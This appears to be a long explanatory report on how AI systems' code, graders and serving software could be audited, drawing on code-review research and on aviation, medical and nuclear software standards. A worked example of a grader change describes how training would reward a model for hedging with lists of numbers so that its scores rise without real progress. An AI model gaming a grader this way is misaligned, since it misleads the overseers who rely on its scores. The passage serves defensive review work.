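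That last claim holds only if the auditor's queries reach the system that the public uses, with the same instructions, filters and servers, and the auditor needs more than queries to check this. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Both sides want auditors to be able to query the model, and they differ mainly over how much further access to require by default. Cen and Alur worry about cost and secrecy, and describe the training procedure as arguably a commercial model's most valuable intellectual property. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work at the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the weights. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who examine nuclear facilities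 on site.

### Two questions

Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a "like", according to Cen and Alur. Anyone who could read the formula the system was meant to maximise would have seen that number. An auditor who could only query the system would have had to infer it from the posts in people's feeds, which many other factors also affected. Facebook didn't notice the resulting problems until 2019, and the public heard of them from a whistleblower in 2021. Casper and colleagues are clearly right about the value of seeing inside the system for this question. But a reader could not have learned from the number alone how it affected the feed. Facebook's data scientists had to study the posts to learn that those that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

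Casper and colleagues use the example of whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to the political views a user reveals. The training code could be identical for a model that does this and one that doesn't, so reading it won't help. An auditor who can query the model can ask the same question once as a conservative and once as a liberal and compare the answers. If they differ consistently, the auditor has found the behaviour, and Cen and Alur are right that every audit should include this test. If they never differ, the auditor knows only about the questions tried. With access to the weights, the auditor could also try to train a classifier, a small program that sorts inputs into categories, to tell from the model's internal numbers which side the user is on. If no classifier could do it, the model would have no information about the user's politics to act on. In practice, the auditor can only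 report that the classifiers tried so far have failed, which is stronger evidence than matching answers but still not proof.

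## How is a code check carried out, and how many faults does it find?

Reviewers miss many faults that are plainly visible in the code. How many they miss depends on how fast they read, how much they read in one sitting and whether they know what to look for. Good records exist for two methods of review, the formal inspection that IBM developed in the 1970s and the quick review of each change that most software organisations use today.

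### Inspection at IBM

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a method for inspecting code in a group of about four people. A moderator runs the inspection and should be a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. The others are the program's designer, the coder who wrote it and a tester, and each reads the code from the perspective of their own job.

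The members first prepare alone by studying the code, a ranking of the kinds of error found in recent inspections, and a checklist of clues for spotting errors. For example, they check whether each branch tests the right condition, such as X = ON and not X = OFF. When the group meets, a reader, usually the coder, talks through the program and covers every branch at least once, while the others ask questions. As soon as they recognise an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reader moves on. They don't look for solutions in the meeting, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time.

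Within a day the moderator writes a report. The coder then fixes the errors, and the moderator checks that no issue remains open. If the fixes change more than 5% of the material, the group inspects all of it again. Managers must never use the results to appraise programmers.

The pace is slow. For systems programs, such as parts of an operating system, Fagan allowed 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting, in sessions of no more than two hours. At those rates, each member spends almost 15 hours on 1,000 lines, and a team of four spends about 59, not counting the time to fix faults. A team checking business software at the insurer Aetna worked faster, covering 709 lines an hour in preparation and 539 in the meeting.

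Fagan measured an inspection's success as the share of the errors already in the product that it found. At Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program found 38 errors per 1,000 statements. Testing the modules separately found another 8 per 1,000, and no more appeared in six months of use, so the inspections had found 82% of the errors. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

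Both figures combine an inspection of the design with a later inspection of the code, so the code inspection alone found a smaller share. The true shares are lower still, because the totals leave out errors that nobody found. Fagan was promoting his own method, though he warned that the IBM results would not represent every situation. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) told each site to set its own checklists and time estimates.

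### Review of a pull request at Google

At Google, a programmer who has changed some code first checks the differences from the old version and any warnings from automatic analysers, then sends the change to a reviewer. A tool suggests reviewers who recently edited or reviewed the same files. The reviewer comments on particular lines, and the programmer revises the code or replies. Once satisfied, the reviewer marks the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), and the programmer can merge it.

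Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed about 9 million changes that went through this process between 2014 and 2016. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one. Over 80% of changes needed at most one round of revisions, and the median review took less than four hours, including waiting time. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing, or roughly 40 minutes per change.

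An early employee introduced the practice mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand, and regarded any bugs found as a bonus. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed engineers about a recent change, all 44 who answered considered code review valuable, but only two said that the comments had found a bug. Many of the changes may have had no bug to find, so the survey doesn't show how often review catches the bugs that are there.

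### What reviewers find

Code reviews at Microsoft found fewer defects than programmers there expected. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 of these programmers, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when the researchers classified 570 review comments, only 78 (14%) concerned defects, while twice as many suggested tidier or more readable code. The defects were mostly simple slips in logic, such as an overlooked special case, and just five comments concerned security.

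Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of a review was understanding the change, and that finding defects required the most understanding. People who already knew the files gave deeper comments. Someone who doesn't understand a change can still comment on its formatting, and one senior developer had often seen colleagues do this while missing security problems.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a count of more than 1,400 changes that reviewers prompted in two open-source projects. A quarter of them corrected what the code did, and the rest made it easier to maintain. A Microsoft paper by Czerwonka and others concluded that reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind, which is too strong as a general claim. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection with AI agents, cites that paper.

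These studies count only the faults that reviewers found. To measure how many they missed, researchers have to plant faults and see how many the reviewers find. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, did this with 29 programmers who averaged 11 years' experience. The researchers put 48 faults into 12 small programs of 75 to 528 lines. Some were serious, such as a hexadecimal converter that used base 8 instead of 16, but most only made the code harder to maintain. The researchers left out bugs that would crash the program because those are too easy to notice. Reviewers who worked without AI help found a median of 50% of the faults in a program, and those who started from a review by GPT-4 did no better.

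How many security faults reviewers find depends heavily on their instructions. *Less is More* (2022) reports an experiment in which about 150 developers reviewed code with two planted vulnerabilities. Among those not told to think about security, 3% found one vulnerability and 21% found the other. Among those told to look for security problems, the shares were about 46% and 62%. One participant admitted concentrating on structure and readability, and another assumed that somebody else would assess the security.

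### How fast to read, and how much to expect

Much of the usual advice on review speed comes from a ten-month study at Cisco, summarised in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Fifty developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product before merging it, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The number of defects found per 1,000 lines fell sharply when a review exceeded 200 lines. The article recommends reading at most 400 lines at once, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. It suggests that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code. Ganssle, an engineer who read the full study, says reviewers got the best results at about 300 lines an hour or less.

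Smart Bear, which analysed the data, sells the review software Cisco used, and Conley wrote in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the study read a bit like a sales pitch. The study's measure is also weak, because a review may find few defects either because the reviewer was careless or because the code was good. In about 15% of the reviews, the programmer had annotated the code for the reviewer beforehand, and those reviews found almost no defects. Smart Bear read a sample of them and concluded that the programmers had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes.

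The 2024 experiment gives a rough cross-check. The programs averaged 251 lines, and the researchers recorded over 50 hours of reviewing. If all of those hours went into the 72 reviews they analysed, and each program was reviewed equally often, the reviewers covered about 360 lines an hour. In 24 of those reviews, the researchers gave the reviewer a list of every planted fault, which did not significantly change the time taken. The 50% detection figure comes from the other 48 reviews.

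A reasonable rate for one person reading the code carefully once is therefore 125 to 400 lines an hour. The low end suits difficult code in which a mistake would be serious. Aetna's team went faster and still did well, but it was reading a business program and had already inspected the design.

A defensible estimate is that one reader finds 30% to 60% of the faults that are visible in the code, if the reader knows what kind to look for. The upper end comes from the experiments, and the lower end is a judgement that allows for real systems being larger and less familiar than the programs in those experiments. A reader without instructions may find as few as 3% to 21% of serious faults of an unexpected kind. Four of the nine published faults in AI systems were visible, or probably visible, in the text of a change, so a reader who finds half of such faults would have caught two. A second reader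 would catch some of those the first missed, and an AI reviewer might too. The best AI reviewer tested in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found 64.2% of a set of bugs that people had noticed only after merging the change.

### What static analysis and tests add

Static analysis checks every line every time, but it finds only the patterns that someone has programmed it to look for. It can catch some faults that human reviewers tend to miss. *SeRe* (2026) cites research in which reviewers often flagged leaks of memory or other resources but missed SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database query. A tool can search for SQL injection by tracing user input through the program.

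The drawback is false alarms. *SeRe* also cites a study in which combining several security tools found more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant. A developer would read roughly four warnings for each one that matters, and may soon stop reading them. Google, which had 110 analysers in 2018, dealt with this by putting a "Not useful" button next to each warning. Its engineers repair or switch off analysers whose warnings get too many "Not useful" clicks.

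Tests and reviewers find different kinds of faults. According to research cited in *Does Order Matter?* (2026), 75% of the defects reviewers find make the code harder to change later but don't break anything now, whereas tests find faults in what the code does. Tests also remain useful after the review. Google runs the relevant ones before each merge, and a developer must explicitly override any failure to go ahead. But an author who has misunderstood the task will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding. Fagan had groups inspect the test plan and test cases as well as the code.

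### Checking an AI system before release

A developer could combine these methods to check a whole AI system, starting with a list of everything that affects its behaviour: the training code, graders, training environments, data, weights, serving code, harness, filters, configuration and outside libraries. Each entry would name the version and the person responsible. The list should also include parts from suppliers, since a third party supplied the test environments that let Claude models reach the internet.

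Next, the developer would freeze a version by recording a hash of every file on the list, so that the code doesn't change while the reviewers are reading it. Any later change would go through as a separate pull request.

Nobody can read all the code at 125 lines an hour, so the developer would then sort it into risk tiers by how much harm a fault could do. The tiers wouldn't depend on the code's length, because even a five-line grader can determine what a model learns.

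| Risk tier | What a fault could do | Examples | How people check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Train the model towards the wrong goal, or remove a limit on what it can do | Graders, permission checks, safety filters, standing instructions, network isolation for tests | A group inspects every line |
| Serious | Make answers worse or expose users' data | Serving code, request routing, data filters | One person reviews each change, with tests aimed at known risks |
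| Routine | Cause inconvenience | Internal charts, page layout | Ordinary review and static analysis |

Some code belongs in a higher tier than its purpose suggests. For example, the outdated code that added old lines to Grok's instructions was as critical as the instructions themselves. Reviewers need to ask which other programs can change or bypass each critical part.

Then they would read the critical tier. For example, one person would need between 21 and 66 hours to read the 8,304 lines of *nanochat*, Karpathy's small chatbot pipeline, once. An inspection team of four, working at the rates for systems programs, would need nearly 490 hours between them. *Does Order Matter?* notes that earlier files tend to get more attention, so the reviewers could start with the most dangerous files, or each start in a different place.

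The developer would run the tests using the same kinds of chip and the same settings as the released system. A test on an ordinary processor would have missed the compiler bug that affected Claude.

The reviewers would also trace each safety claim to the code that implements it. Suppose the developer claims that an AI agent can't send a payment until the user confirms it. A reviewer would find every place in the harness that can send money, check that each one goes through the confirmation step, and look for settings that switch the step off. A tester would then try to send a payment without confirming it. The record would list the claim, the files and lines, the test and its result. If the developer claims that the model refuses to help build weapons, the reviewer may find a filter that supports the claim, but the record should refer to tests for how the model itself behaves.

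The record would list each finding's location, type and severity, and the decision to fix or accept it. The totals also help the developer estimate how many errors remain. Fagan gives the example of a team that usually finds 50% of errors and has just found 10, which suggests that about 10 are left. If the count for a grader is high, rewriting it may be better than patching it.

Sign-off should come from a named person who didn't write the code and has the authority to refuse. That person would compare the record with criteria the developer set before the check began, such as having no serious findings still open in the critical tier. Criteria that people can negotiate just before a release give little protection.

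Finally, to tie the approval to the exact build, the person who signs off would sign a hash of the programs, configuration and weights, and the deployment software would run only a build that matches the hash. This should prevent unapproved changes like the one to Grok's instructions in May 2025. It would also require the developer to approve changes made after release, such as the rewrite that exposed the compiler bug in Claude's serving code.

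### A ten-line change to a grader

Suppose a developer trains a model on arithmetic problems. The grader awards 1 point if the model's answer is exactly the same text as the stored answer, and 0 otherwise. It therefore marks "1,250" as wrong when the stored answer is "1250". An engineer submits a pull request to accept correct numbers however the model formats them, and replaces the comparison with ten lines inside the function `grade(answer, correct)`:

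```python
    # Accept "1,250", "1250.0" or "The answer is 1250."
    text = answer.replace(",", "")
    numbers = re.findall(r"-?\d+(?:\.\d+)?", text)
    if not numbers:
        return 0.0
    target = float(correct)
    for number in numbers:
        if abs(float(number) - target) < 0.01:
            return 1.0
    return 0.0
```

The code removes commas, collects all the numbers in the answer and compares each one with the stored answer. The engineer includes three tests, and all of them pass. "1,250" and "The answer is 1250." score 1, and "1251" scores 0. A general-purpose static analysis tool would probably report no problems.

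The fault is in the loop, which awards the point if any number in the answer is right. "1249, 1250 or 1251" gets full marks. Suppose on some problem 1250 has a 60% chance of being right and 1350 a 40% chance. A model that names only 1250 earns 0.6 points on average, while one that names both earns 1. Training would therefore reward hedging whenever the model is unsure, and might eventually produce a model that lists hundreds of numbers. Its scores would rise throughout, so the engineers might mistake this for progress.

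A reviewer could find the fault, and several others, by asking these questions:

- **What should earn a point, and where has someone written that down?** The ten lines never say that the model must commit to one answer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports tests of AI reviewers on code that was wrong only by a convention of its field. On a function that estimated interest rates, all five runs raised a different issue and declared the code correct. A human reviewer who didn't know the convention could easily do the same.
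- **What is the cheapest way to get a point without solving the problem?** This question leads most directly to the list of guesses.
- **What does the rest of the program pass in as `answer`?** If it passes in the model's reasoning as well, any number in the reasoning can now earn the point. The old grader would have given almost every such answer a 0, and someone would have noticed. The new one would hide the mistake.
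- **Does the code work for every stored answer?** The old grader could handle "3/4", but `float("3/4")` stops the program with an error.
- **Is the margin of 0.01 always small enough?** If the right answer is 0.005, the grader also accepts 0.
- **Which scores change?** The engineer can run both versions on a few thousand recorded answers and read the ones where they disagree.

At 125 lines an hour, a reviewer can read ten lines in about five minutes. Answering these questions could take an hour, because the reviewer has to look at the calling code, the stored answers and the specification, none of which appear in the pull request. Estimates based on reading speed are therefore too low for small changes to critical code.

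A safer repair is to make the model put its answer on a separate final line and have the grader reject that line unless it contains exactly one number. If the grader instead compared only the last number in the response, "The answer is 1250, which I checked in 2 ways" would score 0. The engineer should also add "1249, 1250 or 1251" to the tests with an expected score of 0, so that the test fails if anyone loosens the grader in the same way again.

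## How do aviation, medicine and nuclear power check their software?

In these industries, the more harm a piece of software could do by failing, the more checking it must go through. Software that could crash an airliner if it failed needs dozens of separate checks, many of them by people who didn't write the code, while the software that plays seat-back films needs none. Most of these rules would also suit the ordinary code around an AI model, but they suit the model's weights badly, and in October 2026 regulators and standards bodies were still working out what to use instead.

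### Aviation's five levels

Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that RTCA publishes in the United States and EUROCAE issues in Europe as ED-12C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the standard as a way to meet the certification rules, though it isn't a law. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a developer who uses the standard should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

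An objective is something the developer has to demonstrate, for instance that the source code does what the detailed requirements ask. The level depends on how badly a failure of the software could affect the aircraft, which engineers assess before they apply the standard. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to this industry, gives these numbers:

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
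|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

Some other summaries count three fewer independent objectives at each level from A to D, but the pattern is the same. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that independence means someone who did not produce an item has to verify it. From level C to level A, the total number of objectives rises by only 9, while the number that need independence rises by 25. Much of the extra strictness at level A therefore comes from having a second person do checks that level C already requires. At level D, the standard doesn't require source code review, and testing the program against its main requirements is enough.

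According to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, 43 of the 71 objectives concern verification. These 43 cover the requirements, design and tests as well as the code.

Aviation regulates software development closely because nobody can test software long enough to show that it is safe. The maximum acceptable rate of catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing that a system meets the one-in-a-billion limit would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

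### From requirement to code to test

Suppose a program controls an aircraft's thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If they deployed in flight, they could destroy it, so the program would be level A. The top requirement is that the reversers deploy only on the ground. A more detailed requirement tells the program to send the command only when the sensors on the wheels detect the aircraft's weight and the pilot has pulled a lever. A programmer then writes, in simplified form:

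```python
if on_ground and lever_pulled:
    deploy_reversers()
```

The developer keeps a record that links each high-level requirement to detailed requirements, the detailed requirements to lines of code, and the code to tests. This is called traceability. Someone can use the record to check whether any code implements a requirement and any test checks it, or to find out why a line of code exists. If a line has no requirement behind it, the developer has to justify it or remove it.

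Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level B, every decision also has to come out both ways. Level A adds a rule called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition can change the result on its own. The reverser program has two conditions, so there are four possible tests:

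| Test | On the ground? | Lever pulled? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Deploy |
| 2 | No | Yes | Don't deploy |
| 3 | Yes | No | Don't deploy |
| 4 | No | No | Don't deploy |

Test 1 alone runs every statement, which satisfies level C. Tests 1 and 4 make the decision come out both ways, which satisfies level B. If the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and`, the program would still pass tests 1 and 4, but the reversers would deploy in flight if a pilot touched the lever. MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the position of the lever. Tests 2 and 3 would each expose the mistake.

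Test 4 adds nothing, so MC/DC needs three tests here instead of four. The reduction is much larger for a decision with ten independent conditions, which has 1,024 possible combinations but can satisfy MC/DC with as few as 11 tests. NASA recommends MC/DC in its software handbook when running every combination isn't practical.

In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report a survey in which many developers called the rule difficult and its cost exorbitant. They attribute some of the difficulty to a lack of explanations. They also wrote a longer guide to the rule, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), as part of a team from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and two manufacturers.

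Traceability and coverage don't help if the requirement itself is wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a strong wind, without enough weight on both main wheels for the software to register that it was on the ground. The software held back the thrust reversers and some of the brakes for several seconds, as its requirements specified, so even a perfect check of the code against those requirements would have found no fault. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The pilots had also landed too fast and too far along the runway.

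### Factories, cars, medical devices and spacecraft

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each with a target failure rate. For a SIL 2 system that runs continuously, the target is between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, points out that even the weaker limit allows only about one failure a century, and that testing is unlikely to find a bug that rare. It concludes that developers need more formal methods of analysis.

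IEC 61508 also requires the safety assessor to be more independent at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). At the lowest level, a separate person can assess the system's safety, while at the highest the assessor has to belong to a separate organisation. The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence only as a way for a system to correct its own faults, and it recommends against this from SIL 2 upwards.

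ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest (the reverse of aviation's order). At level D, the standard highly recommends MC/DC, and the safety assessor must be independent of the department that developed the product.

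IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, sorts software into three classes by the harm it could cause. Class A software can't cause injury, class B can cause an injury that isn't serious, and class C can cause death or serious injury. Developers of class C software have to write a detailed design for each unit of the program. A manufacturer can sometimes move software into a lower class by adding a safeguard outside it, such as a mechanical valve that limits the dose from a pump whatever the program commands. A similar approach could help AI developers, who can limit what a model can do even when they can't predict its behavior.

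The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly reviews documents. Before it allows a medical device onto the market, it asks the manufacturer for a risk analysis, the software's requirements, test results and a list of known, unfixed bugs, with more detail for riskier devices. It doesn't normally ask for the source code. In its 2002 guidance on software validation, the FDA says it is extremely difficult for developers to validate their own work, and it prefers independent evaluation where possible, especially when the risk is high.

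NASA has a facility for independent verification and validation in Fairmont, West Virginia. It aims for three kinds of independence: the analysts choose their own methods and decide what to examine, they report to different managers from the developers, and the project being checked doesn't control their budget. When an AI company hires an outside auditor under a contract that sets the scope, the auditor may have only the second kind.

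### What thorough checking has cost

The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Suffolk, England, has a computer system that shuts it down when conditions reach safety limits. Westinghouse supplied the software, which has about 100,000 lines and runs in four parallel channels. Two of the four must agree before the system acts. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, an energy minister told Parliament in 1991 that the nuclear inspectors would not let the software operate until the power company, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

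Part of the evidence came from an analysis of the finished code, described in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993). The analysts used MALPAS, a set of tools that turns a program into a mathematical form so that people can compare what the program computes with its specification. This is much slower than ordinary static analysis. Two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, also worked on showing that the source code matched the contents of the memory chips. AI developers also face this problem of connecting code to a running system.

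Even after all this, Nuclear Electric didn't rely on the software alone. The reactor has a second protection system that doesn't use computers, so a mistake in the code could not disable both.

The British nuclear industry still uses the method. Atkins, an engineering firm, agreed to analyse the protection software for the reactors at Hinkley Point C, and Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* calls the work the biggest formal proof yet with MALPAS. The operator can't load fuel until the assessment is complete, according to Power Technology. EDF, which is building the plant, also checks software more thoroughly when the risk is higher. Its analysts typically use a bug-finding tool on Class 2 software, and on the more critical Class 1 software they add a tool that can prove the absence of certain errors, such as dividing by zero. One project had about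 one defect per 14,000 lines, according to MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*. MathWorks sells both tools, so it has an interest in publicising good results.

Keeping the Space Shuttle's flight software nearly free of faults for years took about 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year, Charles Fishman reported in the 1996 Fast Company article *They Write the Right Stuff*. The program had roughly 420,000 lines of code. Its last three versions had one known error each, and the last 11 had 17 in total. Programmers and verifiers worked in separate groups with separate managers, and they found about 85% of the errors before formal testing began.

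They also wrote down far more than most programmers do. One upgrade, which let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, changed 6,366 lines of code and had 2,500 pages of specifications. As at Sizewell B, the designers included a backup in case everyone had missed a mistake. Four of the Shuttle's computers ran the main software, and a fifth ran a backup program written by a different company.

The developers of seL4 went further and proved their program correct. seL4 is a kernel, the central part of an operating system, and controls what every other program can access. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a computer-checked proof that the C code behaves exactly as specified. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The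 proof took about 20, including about 9 spent on tools and methods that others could reuse.

Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. That is a strong result for formal proof, although the earlier testing had not been especially thorough. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the assembly code were correct. Later work also checked the compiled program for one type of processor. The fault in Claude's compiler would have called for this kind of check.

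seL4 is almost the same size as *nanochat*, Karpathy's small chatbot program. Inspecting *nanochat* with four people at Fagan's rates would take a total of nearly 490 person-hours. The seL4 proof took 11 person-years, or about 20,000 hours at 1,800 working hours a year, which is about 40 times as many. The inspection would leave an unknown number of faults, whereas the proof rules out every departure from the specification if its assumptions hold. But a team could attempt such a proof only for the parts of *nanochat* that have an exact specification.

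### Which rules fit an AI system

An AI system's harness, serving code, graders and rule-based filters are ordinary programs, so a developer could apply the rules above to most of them now. Some of the published faults at AI companies are the kind these rules target.

Under two-way traceability, for example, someone would have had to name the requirement served by the outdated code that added old lines to Grok's instructions in July 2025. If the code served none, the developer would have had to remove it or show that nothing could switch it on by accident.

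The compiler bug that affected Claude is another example. At level A, DO-178C requires developers to verify any compiled code they can't trace back to the source, and it calls for many of the tests to run on the real hardware or an equivalent. Both steps would have directed attention to the chip, though neither would have guaranteed finding such an erratic bug.

A third rule is that aviation treats a tool more strictly if people rely on its output without checking it. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, applies the same principle to AI tools. If someone fully and independently verifies what the tool produces, the tool may not need separate approval. Otherwise, it needs approval at a level that matches the risk. Under this approach, a company using an AI tool to write code could either check the code or show that the tool is reliable.

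Much of the infrastructure under an AI system would be hard to bring up to these standards. PyTorch changes dozens of times a day, and its contributors didn't write it from traced safety requirements. A developer could reserve the strictest rules for the critical tier and keep that code separate enough that faults elsewhere can't bypass it. Aircraft software designers do this because otherwise every program on a shared computer would have to meet the standard for the most dangerous one.

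### Why the rules don't fit a learned component

In its slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the joint AI committee of EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International listed three assumptions behind existing certification: engineers start from knowledge such as written requirements, people design the software so that others can understand it, and the source code traces back to what the system is supposed to do. All three assumptions fail for trained models, because people don't write the weights.

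Coverage fails for a different reason. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from aerospace companies, explains that every neuron in a network is active to some degree on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The reverser program had a branch that some tests reached and others didn't. A typical network puts every input through the same multiplications and additions, and its behaviour differs only because the numbers do. Running Karpathy's name generator on "emma" would exercise nearly all of the model's code whether or not anyone had trained it, so the coverage report would look the same for a model that invents good names and one that produces gibberish.

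EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which requires evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the process. The developer first defines the conditions in which the model will operate. The training data must cover those conditions without critical gaps, and the developer documents every step from the raw data to the final model so that an investigator can trace a fault to its cause. Engineers then measure the model's performance on separate data and estimate how much worse it could be on new inputs. Finally, they show that the model behaves the same after they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. The usual standards still apply to the ordinary software that runs the model.

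This is a sensible replacement for traceability, but it gives weaker evidence. From a traced requirement, a reviewer can learn what the reversers will do whenever the aircraft is in the air, whereas a test on separate data supports only a statistical claim, and only if the data resemble real operation. By the same 3/*n* rule, a developer would need 300,000 hours of realistic operation without a failure to support a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, the rate that Rapita Systems gives for level C. That is hard but perhaps possible with simulation. Level A would again require three billion hours.

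Regulators have set a similar limit. EASA will at first accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B. The developer must train the model on labelled examples before installing it, and the model must not continue to learn in use. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these restrictions to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques.

### The state of the new standards in late 2026

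EASA has published guidance on AI, but its detailed rules were still proposals in September 2026. Its second concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, and it planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, as Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. A third concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 12, adds reinforcement learning, the method developers use to train chatbots on a grader's scores. It also covers systems that operate with no person present.

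EASA's guidance describes what developers should demonstrate but gives less help with how to demonstrate it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting the objectives. It also identifies a remaining problem in tracing assumptions about an aircraft's operation down to the neural network. Traceability is therefore difficult again at a higher level, between the description of the operating environment and the data.

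The joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, is meant to give European and American regulators a common method. The committee writing it has existed since 2019. The first SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to address. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but that October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31.

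The first edition will also be limited to models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, in uses no higher than level C. It leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition, so a chatbot that learned from a grader would fall outside the standard even if an airline wanted it only for a minor advisory task.

The FAA has so far preferred to learn from individual projects. Collins Aerospace, for example, used a small neural network to replace an algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, because the network needs less computing. The company chose this function because it is only level D and the pilot makes the decision. It gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The network had to meet the same safety standard as conventional software.

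The FAA also criticizes the draft standard for concentrating on how people develop a model and not enough on the resulting model. The agency wants developers to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them. Casper and colleagues disagree with Cen and Alur about AI audits along similar lines. For a learned component, the FAA has the better argument, because two models from the same well-run process can behave differently. Evidence about the process is still useful for finding the cause when a model fails its tests.

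In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 26262 to cover AI in road vehicles. Car makers who follow it must set safety requirements for the AI component, control the data throughout its life, and argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A PAS, or publicly available specification, has a lower status than a full international standard, and after at most six years ISO must convert it into another kind of standard or withdraw it.

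The FDA has addressed what to do when a developer retrains a model after approval, a problem that the aviation standards have mostly postponed. Normally a significant change to a medical device requires a new application. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without applying again if it follows the plan.

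Suppose a company sells a model that looks for tumours in scans, and the company expects to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan would state which data the company will use, how many tumours the new version has to find and how many false alarms it may raise. If the new version falls short, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also can't use the plan to make the model diagnose a different disease.

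AI developers could write similar plans for their frequent updates and fix the tests and pass marks before training begins. This would work well for a safety filter, which has one job and a measurable error rate. It would be much harder for a new chatbot model, because the developer may not know which abilities the model will gain until after training.

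## What have courts and investigators learned from reading source code?

Outsiders who read code after an accident or during a lawsuit have found serious faults that the makers had missed. One fault could hold a car's throttle open, and another could change the result of a drunk-driving test. They have had much more difficulty proving that a particular fault caused a particular harm. Nearly all of these cases involve ordinary software, so they show what code reading can achieve when people wrote every rule the system follows.

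### Toyota's throttle software

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars after drivers reported sudden acceleration. The company blamed sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the accelerator. Critics suspected the electronic throttle, in which a computer reads the pedal's position and a motor opens the throttle. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to investigate.

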